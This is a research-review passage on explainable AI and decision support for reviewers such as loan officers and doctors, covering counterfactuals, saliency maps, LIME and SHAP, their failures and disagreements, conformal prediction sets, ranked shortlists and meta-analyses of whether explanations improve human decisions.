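Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with £45,000. Software finds such counterfactuals by searching. A common method looks for the altered case that minimises

λ × (output − desired output)² + distance from the original case.

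The search raises λ until the output is close enough to the desired one. The explanation the applicant receives depends largely on how the search measures distance. A pound of income and a year of age are not comparable, so programmers usually divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people.

A decision often has more than one counterfactual. In Model 1, removing either the missed payment or the job change would bring the risk below 0.6. Wachter and colleagues suggest showing several counterfactuals, because the nearest one may involve something the person cannot change. They also suggest changing related inputs, such as income and occupation, together so that the result describes a realistic future.

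A counterfactual shows a loan officer how close an application is to the model's dividing line and what would move it across. The officer can easily check it by entering the altered application and running the model, which nobody can do with a Shapley value. But a true counterfactual can describe a bad reason. Wachter and colleagues imagine somebody who considers a person trustworthy for being a Capricorn. It would then be true that the person would not have seemed trustworthy under another star sign, even though a star sign is no reason to trust anyone.

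### Heat maps

A photograph may have a million pixels, far too many to remove in every combination. Many heat maps instead use the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. If a model's output is *w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂, the gradient is the two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. For a neural network, software can calculate the gradient for every pixel in a single pass backwards through the network.

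Raw gradients tend to look speckled, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated gradients, another popular method, averages them along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.

A saliency map is a coloured overlay that shows a radiologist which parts of an image the network's output is sensitive to, but not how the network used those parts. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". A radiologist who sees only the map for "malignant" can't tell whether the map for "benign" would highlight the same area.

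### Similar past cases

An image network converts each image into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers before it produces an answer. Software can compare the list for a new scan with the lists for earlier scans and display the closest matches with their outcomes. A radiologist might see five earlier lesions, four of which turned out to be malignant.

The display shows what happened to patients whose scans the network represents similarly to the current one. Its advantage is that the radiologist can compare the lesions directly, and the outcomes come from biopsies rather than the model. But an ordinary network, unlike a prototype model, doesn't compare the scan with these cases to reach its answer. A different measure of similarity could also select different patients.

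Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a particular training case had been left out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this method and other post-hoc attributions can succeed in principle but are not guaranteed to, because ordinary training rewards correct predictions and does nothing to make a model explainable.

### Checking explanations against the model

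Researchers can test an explanation method on a model that people can already read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to judge each product review. LIME, which used only the models' outputs, found more than 90% of those words.

Explanations of opaque models have to be tested indirectly. In a deletion test, researchers remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's support for its answer falls. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports such tests on 100 cases with a small language model. On one task, removing the top-ranked words lowered the log-odds of the answer by 4.8 for LIME, 4.7 for KernelSHAP and 4.1 for a simpler method that ranks words by deleting them one at a time. So LIME and KernelSHAP are good at finding words that matter when several are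 deleted at once, which is close to how they produce their rankings.

Some heat maps failed a more basic check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all together or layer by layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should differ from the trained network's. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data. Such a map might convincingly outline a tumour even if the network cannot recognise tumours.

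However, the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained and random networks clearly differed. A hospital would therefore have to run the check on its own network and scans.

Even methods that pass such tests are open to Rudin's objection that an approximation must be wrong somewhere, and the reviewer doesn't know where. If a simple explanation model agrees with an opaque one in 90% of cases, a judge can't tell whether the defendant's case is among the other 10%.

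An explanation can also match a model's outputs without using the same factors. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, the tool that predicts re-arrest. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS could have produced the same scores from age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the data.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) notes that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation while the prediction stays the same. Two nearly identical applicants could then be refused for different stated reasons. LIME could be defended on the grounds that its linear model only needs to be right near the case under review, but this defence assumes that similar cases get similar explanations. An applicant who disputes the stated reasons is also disputing an approximation of the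 model, and the model's decision may not depend on those reasons.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Nearly all routinely used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two methods disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

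The researchers then measured the disagreement among six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The amount varied a great deal:

- On a network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.
- On news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same place for fewer than 10% of the top words.
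- On photographs divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate survey, 14 people who had faced the problem at work described how they dealt with it. Seven had personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no solution. Only two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model better. The survey is small, but it suggests that the reasons a reviewer sees may depend on which explanation method a data scientist prefers.

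Some disagreement is harmless. LIME and SHAP gave different figures for Model 1 because they weight the altered cases differently. Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* that there is no single "true explanation" for all methods to approximate, and they compare the methods to different magnifying lenses. This is a good defence for an expert who knows how the methods differ, but not for a loan officer who gets one set of bars and doesn't know that another method would have put a different input at the top.

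Training can also reduce the disagreement. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) penalised a network during training whenever two gradient methods gave different attributions. On housing data, this raised the share of pairs of inputs that SmoothGrad and LIME ordered the same way from 56% to 79%, even though the penalty used neither method. On a different dataset, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that more agreement doesn't necessarily make a model more interpretable. The penalty probably works by pushing the network towards a linear model, for which most methods already give compatible answers.

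### What an attribution cannot tell

A loan officer might look at a positive bar for income and infer that a slightly higher income would raise the score further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods that are "complete" and "linear", such as SHAP and integrated gradients. In plain words, its conditions are:

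- The attributions add up to the difference between this output and the average output for some reference cases (completeness).
- If the model just adds up a separate curve for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own curve (linearity).
- The model is of a flexible type, which can behave in one way near the case and in another way further off. Most neural networks are flexible enough.
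- The input can take many values, and some of the reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

To see why, suppose a score depends only on income. By completeness, the attribution for income must equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If the score is 0.7 and the average is 0.5, the attribution is +0.2, whether the score is rising, falling or flat around that income. An attribution of zero means only that the applicant's score is average, and income may still affect it. Linearity extends the same problem to models with many inputs.

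Suppose someone reads attributions with a rule such as "if the bar is above 0.1, more income will help". The theorem implies that, across all the models the bank might have, the rule's guaranteed rate of correct alarms cannot exceed its worst rate of false alarms, which is no better a guarantee than flipping a coin would give.

This result describes a worst case that might not arise in real networks. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would increase the output, and if the output responded much to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method did about as well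 as guessing.

These results are compatible with the good scores in deletion tests. Deleting a word is a large change, and KernelSHAP works by trying such changes. Bilodeau and colleagues asked about small changes to one input, which a gradient measures more directly. Their theorem also doesn't apply to linear models. In a linear model, if SHAP treats the inputs as unrelated, an input's bar is its weight times the difference between the applicant's figure and the average (figure minus average). Dividing the bar by that difference gives the weight, whose sign is the direction of the effect. The bar's own sign isn't enough, because it flips when the applicant is below average.

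In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) conclude more broadly that explanations produced after the fact are informative only for simple models. They start with all the models that would give this output for this applicant, then keep only those that would also give the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one. They measure this using Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the models in a set could fit random labels.

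By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general. For example, an applicant may learn that £45,000 would have been enough, but a model that can have any shape might still refuse someone with £50,000. These explanations become informative if the developer can vouch that the output never changes abruptly or that the tree is shallow. Another remedy is an explanation that holds for a whole region around the applicant instead of a single point.

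The standard is demanding because it measures how much an explanation reveals about the whole model. A loan officer may only need to know about one applicant, and "This person would have been approved with £45,000" is still true and useful to that officer even if it reveals nothing about anyone else.

### Explanations that hide a bias

LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on altered cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. A dishonest developer can exploit this by training a detector to tell real applications from altered ones. The system then applies a rule that discriminates by race to the real applications and a harmless rule to the altered ones, so LIME and SHAP mostly describe the harmless rule.

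Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated the trick in 2020 on data that included the COMPAS records, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes such an explanation as faithful to a different model from the one that makes the decisions. A loan officer would see an ordinary bar chart with race ranked near the bottom.

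Explanations can also hide bias unintentionally. If ethnicity and postcode are closely correlated, SHAP may divide the credit between them according to that correlation, so neither appears to have an alarming influence. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* adds that linear approximations such as LIME's are less accurate for people with unusual combinations of risk factors, who may belong disproportionately to minority groups. An auditor who wants a guarantee has to inspect the model's weights or insist on a readable model.

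### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the model enough times to answer it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a score changes by more than 1% when one input moves by up to 5%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. If such a change exists, their formula gives each random trial at least a 40% chance of revealing it, so five trials would reveal it at least 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), with no false alarms.

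The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs vary together. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear on an X-ray, the researchers calculate that catching the effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. A developer can leave a computer to do that overnight, but a reviewer mostly has simpler questions. If the loan officer can delete the job change from the form and rerun Model 1, they see the resulting risk of 0.50 at once.

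Other defenders accept that explanations are approximations but argue that they are still useful. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to scientific models, which also simplify and are literally false. It adds that a readable model also simplifies the world. The paper says people must know where a simplification fails, and the comparison works best when they do. A doctor looking at LIME's bars usually has no warning of this, unlike an engineer who knows when a model can't ignore friction.

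Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and people rely on them anyway. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changes in the input. A doctor who can do that has a working understanding of the system, even if the explanation misses its inner workings. (Whether such displays lead to better decisions is a separate question.)

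Biecek and Samek would rather use explanations to question a model than to justify its decisions, and think developers are the best audience for them. The standard example comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

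In another of their tests, a classifier that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" was 94% accurate on held-out messages from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and happened to appear almost entirely in the atheist group. On religious and atheist websites, its accuracy was only 57%. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, could use the explanations to pick a better classifier.

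Both faults were easy to recognise, since anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. Explanations may be less useful for finding subtler faults. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite research by Julius Adebayo and others in which explanations sometimes failed to reveal that a model relied on a misleading pattern.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by 49 researchers, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) accept that post-hoc methods are useful for debugging but want the field to stop using them to win users' trust. They propose that experts in each domain test systems' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that perform well. A loan officer might then see how often the model had been right about similar applicants, without needing to know how it works.

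## Should the reviewer see one answer, a ranked list or a set of options?

A display can show how sure a system is and which other answers are possible, instead of explaining why the system reached its answer. Suppose a doctor is reviewing a photograph of a patch of skin, and a model has given eczema a score of 0.48, psoriasis 0.35, ringworm 0.12 and melanoma 0.05. The screen could present this result in four common ways.

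| Display | What the doctor sees | What the doctor can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Eczema | That psoriasis is close behind |
| Recommendation with a confidence figure | Eczema, 48% | What makes up the other 52% |
| Ranked list of fixed length | 1. Eczema, 2. Psoriasis, 3. Ringworm | How likely each one is, or whether the model was sure |
| Prediction set | Eczema or psoriasis | Which of the two is likelier, and what just missed the cut |

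Designers can combine these formats, for example by printing a score next to each item on a ranked list. The choice of format matters most when there are many possible answers. In a yes-or-no decision such as bail, 80% confidence in one answer means 20% in the other, so a list or a set adds almost nothing to that figure.

### What a confidence figure is worth

A neural network first produces a raw number *z* for each possible answer. The softmax function then converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

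score of answer *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all answers *j*.

The softmax turns raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 into 67%, 24% and 9%. The formula does not guarantee that these percentages match how often the network is right, and networks are often overconfident. Scores are calibrated if answers with a score of 70% are right 70% of the time, and so on for every other score. A common fix is to divide the raw numbers by a constant, chosen using cases with known answers, before applying the softmax. Dividing by 2 lowers the top score in this example from 67% to 51% and leaves the order unchanged.

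A reviewer can combine a calibrated probability with the harm that different mistakes would do. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who assesses skin photographs remotely and might send a patient straight to a specialist because of a rare but deadly condition. Say an unnecessary referral does 1 unit of harm and a missed melanoma does 50. If the risk of melanoma is 5%, not referring does 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units of harm on average, which is more than an unnecessary referral would do, so the doctor should refer. The doctor couldn't work this out from "eczema, 48%" alone, because it doesn't give the risk of melanoma.

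Confidence figures are less reliable when new cases differ from those used for calibration. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label photographs using 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help, and the others saw the model's top answer with its softmax score, its top ten answers with scores, or a prediction set. Twelve of each person's 16 photographs had severe artificial blur, snow or frost. For one batch of these, the model's top answer was wrong every time. People who saw that answer and its score labelled 16.9% of the batch correctly, compared with 23.6% for people without help.

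So the score didn't protect people from a wrong answer. However, the experimenters classed a photograph as "hard" if the model gave the true label a score of less than about 49%. Because they picked these photographs for the model's poor performance, the experiment can't show how often reviewers would meet such cases at work.

### How to build a prediction set

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs some cases that the model did not train on and whose answers are known. Suppose a clinic has nine such cases and wants sets that contain the true diagnosis 80% of the time.

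1. For each of the nine cases, subtract the model's score for the true diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the model gave the truth little support. Say the results, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
2. Add one to the number of cases, multiply by the desired rate and round up: (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-smallest result, 0.70, becomes the threshold.
3. For a new patient, subtract the score of every possible diagnosis from 1 and keep each diagnosis whose result is no higher than the threshold. In our example, eczema (0.52) and psoriasis (0.65) pass, while ringworm (0.88) and melanoma (0.95) do not.

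This works because the new patient's true diagnosis also has a result, which is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the other nine. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the true diagnosis passes. The argument holds even for a bad model, although a bad model will produce long sets. It assumes that the new patient is like the nine earlier ones, so it may fail if the clinic buys a different camera.

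If the clinic asks for 90%, the threshold rises to the ninth-smallest result, 0.90, and the set also includes ringworm. For 95%, the threshold would be the tenth-smallest result, but there are only nine, so the set has to include every diagnosis.

The simple scoring rule can also give the doctor an empty set when the model is very unsure. If the model's scores were 0.28, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20, for example, no diagnosis would pass. Researchers therefore often use a rule that adds up the scores from the most likely diagnosis down to the true one, which tends to give longer sets for uncertain cases.

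### An average over patients

The 80% is an average over many patients, so it can hide large differences between them. If one patient in ten has a rare condition, a clinic could reach 90% overall by covering 95% of patients with common conditions but only 45% of those with rare ones. Hullman and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee the rate for each individual without further assumptions about the data. Some methods come closer by guaranteeing it for chosen groups of patients, but they need more data.

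People often misread the guarantee as a statement about the case in front of them. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets a 95% set containing diseases B and D to mean there is a 95% probability that the patient has one of the two. In one of the main experiments on prediction sets, participants saw the words "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". A more accurate wording would be "Sets made this way contain the right answer in about 92 cases out of 100".

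The rate also depends on which cases the clinic used for calibration. With nine cases and a target of 80%, the long-run rate has a 90% chance of falling between 57% and 96%. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to roughly 78% to 82%. The formal guarantee holds for any number of cases because it is an average over the different sets of cases the clinic could have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few calibration cases.

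### Do people choose better from a set?

A set often includes the right answer when the model's top answer is wrong. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that, across four cancer classification tasks, the set contained the right answer for 79.7% of the samples the model misclassified. One patient's set contained three breast cancer categories that left the patient's status for a protein called HER2 uncertain, so a doctor could see which test to order next. But the reviewer still has to pick the right answer from the set.

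*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial that tested this with 450 people. Participants identified everyday objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in Reddit comments, or what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a politician or a sports team. For each task, one group had no help, one saw the model's three most likely answers and one saw a conformal set. The researchers calibrated the sets to contain the right answer about as often as the three-item lists did. Neither showed the model's ranking or scores.

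| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's top answer | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Sets containing the right answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average number of items in a set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Gain in accuracy over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gain in accuracy over three-item lists | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations, calculated almost exactly like Hedges' g. For emotions, the gain of 0.4 over three-item lists corresponded to an accuracy of 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for the lists. Sets clearly saved time only in the task with names.

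On objects, people with sets did better than either the model or people alone. On emotions and names, they would have done better by accepting the model's top answer every time. Sets also tended to make people do worse on the kinds of object that the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries.

The sets helped most when they contained a single item. A three-item list always includes at least two wrong answers, even when the model has high confidence in the right one. When the researchers lengthened the sets for emotions to an average of 2.77 items, accuracy fell to 56.9%. This is good evidence for shortening the list when the model's confidence is high. But a set with one item is a single recommendation, and the trial had no group that saw the top answer with a confidence figure.

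Zhang and colleagues did make that comparison. Overall, people labelled 41% of photographs correctly without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with a prediction set. The small overall differences conceal large ones between types of photograph:

| Photographs | Top answer with score | Top ten with scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, distorted | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
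| Hard, undistorted, about 8 labels per set | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Hard, distorted, about 30 labels per set | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, distorted, about 91 labels per set | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets were the worst display for the easy photographs and the best for the hard ones. But people who had no help labelled 52.2% of the hard photographs correctly, so looking through 91 labels did not improve accuracy. When people shown sets mislabelled an undistorted photograph, the right label was in the set 60% of the time.

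The sets' overall lead of two or three points therefore depends on the mix of cases. Three quarters of these photographs were distorted and half were hard. A clinic with mostly easy cases might do better with a single answer. It couldn't learn this by asking its doctors which display they liked, because participants were willing to pay about the same for all three ($1.70 to $1.84).

### Should the reviewer be able to go outside the set?

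In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022), Straitouri, Wang and colleagues proposed making people choose from the system's set of options, so that they don't have to judge when to trust the system. The designer decides how large the sets should be. Larger sets miss the right answer less often but are harder to choose from.

That proposal had been tested only with simulated experts. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested it with 2,751 people, who sorted noisy images into 16 categories such as "elephant" and "truck". Some had to choose from the set, while others could select "Other" and then pick any category. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate across the whole useful range of settings. Those who could pick any category sometimes found the right answer when it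 was missing from the set, but they more often got the answer wrong when the set contained it.

The researchers also looked for the setting at which people choose best, instead of fixing the rate at 90% or 95% in advance. They assumed that someone who picks the right answer from a long set would also pick it from any shorter set that contains it. This let them infer from each response what would have happened at many other settings, which made the search much faster. The data fitted a weaker version of this assumption, in that people were more accurate on average with shorter sets, except on easy images.

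Restricting people to the model's options makes sense when the model is more accurate than they are. Here, participants alone were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. But a doctor who has examined the patient may know something the model does not, and if a compulsory set omits the right diagnosis, the doctor has to choose a wrong one. A compulsory set also removes the reviewer's authority to reject the system's output.

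### What to do with a set

Hullman and colleagues argue that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined. A set containing eczema and melanoma doesn't show whether the risk of melanoma is 3% or 45%. The doctor has to judge that risk or adopt a rule for using the set.

One rule for using a set is to prepare for the worst outcome in it. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that sets are ideal for people who want to make their worst case as good as possible, but not every reviewer should be that cautious. The rule can also be too careless, because it ignores everything outside the set. Melanoma, at 5%, was not in our patient's set, so a doctor who followed the rule would not refer the patient, which would be a mistake at the costs given earlier.

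Recent theoretical work tries to connect prediction sets more closely to decisions. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) examines which guarantees would justify the worst-case rule, and *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the best sets and the best decision rule together. A hospital that followed this approach could make melanoma much harder to exclude from the set than eczema. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) still reports a gap between progress on these methods and their practical impact, and suggests this is because a prediction is almost never the end goal.

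The best length for a set also depends on who is reading it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme readers, an expert who always recognises the right answer if the set contains it and a guesser who picks from the set at random. If a set of five contains the right answer, the expert succeeds every time and the guesser 20% of the time. A longer set can only help the expert, but extra wrong answers make the guesser less likely to be right. Most reviewers fall between the two, so a hospital might need longer sets for consultants than for students.

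### Shortlists and the pull of the first item

A ranked list tells the reader which answer the system considers likeliest, but it may also draw the reader towards the first item. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, built a mathematical model of this situation. An algorithm ranks all the possible answers and shows the top few, and a person picks one of those. Both make random errors. The probability of any particular ranking is proportional to

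exp(−φ × number of pairs in the wrong order),

where a higher φ means greater accuracy. The following table gives the chance of choosing the best of three answers when the algorithm shows two. The less accurate party has a φ of 1, and the more accurate algorithm has 1.3.

| | Algorithm alone | Person alone | Shortlist of two, then person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
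| Equally accurate, person fully anchored | 66.5% | 66.5% | 55.2% |
| More accurate algorithm, independent errors | 74.2% | 66.5% | 71.4% |

In the first row, the algorithm often removes an answer that would have misled the person, and the person often corrects the algorithm's first choice. Donahue and colleagues prove that when the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and make independent errors, a shortlist of two always beats either one alone.

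A fully anchored person treats the algorithm's order as the truth but still makes random errors when choosing. They no longer use their own knowledge to correct the algorithm, so departing from its first item does harm on balance. Donahue and colleagues prove that such a person and the algorithm together always do worse than the algorithm alone, however long the shortlist. In their simulations, a partly anchored person working with the algorithm could still do better than either alone, provided the anchoring was weak or the list was short.

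The last row may be the most relevant to reviewers with a strong AI system. Even without anchoring, the person wrongly rejects more of the algorithm's first choices than they correct. A shortlist is useful over a much wider range when the person is more accurate than the algorithm. The model restricts the person to the options on the list and leaves out the time it takes to read them.

*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) includes the effort of reading recommendations in a model of shopping assistants. Each extra recommendation makes the list more likely to contain something the customer wants, but the customer has to read it. If a customer leaves three yes-or-no preferences unstated, covering every combination takes eight products. The customer can shorten the list by describing what they want more precisely,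 but that also takes effort. Similarly, a reviewer could tell a diagnostic system about an examination finding and get fewer possible diagnoses back.

### Lists of diagnoses

Doctors already list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, which is called a differential diagnosis. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) reports a small randomised trial in which 22 physicians each read 16 written cases, with two minutes per case. Half the physicians also saw an AI system's ten most likely diagnoses. All of them could write down up to three diagnoses per case, and an answer counted as correct if it included the right one.

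The list made almost no difference overall. Physicians answered 57.4% of cases correctly with it and 56.3% without it, though with so few physicians, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 12. The experimenters chose the cases so that the list contained the right diagnosis in half of them. In those cases, physicians scored 84.1% with the list and 72.7% without it. In the other half, they scored 30.7% with it and 38.6% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they suggest that the list helped when it contained the right diagnosis and did harm when it did not.

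An earlier aid, the printed checklist of possible diagnoses, showed the same benefit but not the harm. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, participants wrote their own lists of alternatives. Their lists included the right diagnosis 69% of the time with a simple prompt, 89% with a checklist that contained it and 66% with a checklist that did not.

The AI lists influenced what the physicians wrote. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), a further analysis of the same trial, found that 70.2% of the diagnoses from physicians with the list matched an item on it, compared with 55.1% from those who never saw it. The difference was smallest for the physicians' first choice (10 percentage points) and largest for their third (19 points). Even when the list did not contain the right diagnosis,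 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who had the list matched an item on it.

The system in this trial predates diagnostic tools based on language models, which can show their reasoning as well as a list. In a radiology trial, a ranked list of diagnoses did worse than step-by-step reasoning. How physicians use the list may matter as much as its quality. Most of the residents and senior physicians said they had thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, whereas most interns had looked at it soon after reading the case. Interns with the list wrote down only wrong diagnoses taken from it in 25% of cases, compared with 9.4% for senior physicians, though only three interns had the list.

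## Do explanations improve decisions on average?

On average, adding an explanation to AI advice improves people's decisions very little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose between fixed answers, such as whether a borrower would repay. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people who worked alone (Hedges' g = 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only slightly better than people who received AI advice without an explanation (g = 0.09, 0.01 to 0.16).

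Individual scores in such experiments often have a standard deviation of around 10 percentage points. With that spread, explained advice adds about five correct decisions per 100 over working alone, and the explanation itself accounts for about one of them. An experiment would need some 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the explanation's effect. With 100 people per group, which is closer to the usual size, it could reliably detect only effects of about g = 0.4 or larger. This is one reason individual experiments so often report no significant difference.

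Even the average of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study with a standard checklist for randomised trials, on which a study gets a worse rating if, for example, it doesn't report how the researchers assigned people to groups. The advantage of explained over unexplained advice was 0.05 in the studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Without those four, the average falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which is compatible with no effect.

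The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average advantage over unexplained advice was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The estimates for past cases and counterfactuals are uncertain by about ±0.2, so one type could still be modestly better than another. Haag also grouped counterfactuals, which show what changes would alter the AI's answer, with "anchors", which are rules listing the facts that are enough to fix it. The two give reviewers almost opposite information.

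The near-zero average conceals some large benefits and harms, but most of the variation between experiments came from five unusual results. When Haag removed them, the average barely changed, from 0.09 to 0.10, and the remaining results varied little more than they would by chance.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) lists the results of an experiment in which people judged from photographs whether a meal's fat content was above a certain level. Participants were right 46.5% of the time alone, 68% with AI advice and 74% with advice and explanations. Of the total gain of 27.5 percentage points, 21.5 came with the advice alone, and the other six could be due to chance.

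Many experiments can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice because no group received advice without an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues found 33 comparisons between explained advice and no help, but only 11 between explained and unexplained advice. The average effect was 0.59 for the 33 comparisons and 0.07 (interval −0.15 to 0.30) for the 11. They warn readers not to treat the larger figure as evidence that explanations help.

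Haag's analysis agrees closely with the earlier one by Schemmer and colleagues, but it is not an independent check because the two share several experiments. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence figure as a kind of explanation, whereas Haag counts it as part of ordinary AI advice. An explanation has less to add when the advice already includes a confidence figure.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared three groups, who had no AI, AI predictions, or predictions with explanations called anchors. According to figures that Schemmer and colleagues collected, people who predicted strangers' incomes from census data were right 64% of the time alone, 70% with the AI's prediction, and 73% with the prediction and an anchor. For predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, the figures were 63.7%, 63.9% and 60.0%. The paper concludes that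 explanations did not specifically improve decisions.

### Better than the better of the two

A hospital that could let either the doctor or the AI system decide alone needs to know whether the two together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The table compares these results with those of the other two analyses.

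| Comparison | Analysis | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no help | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| | Schemmer and colleagues (2022) | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Explained against unexplained advice | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| | Schemmer and colleagues (2022) | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
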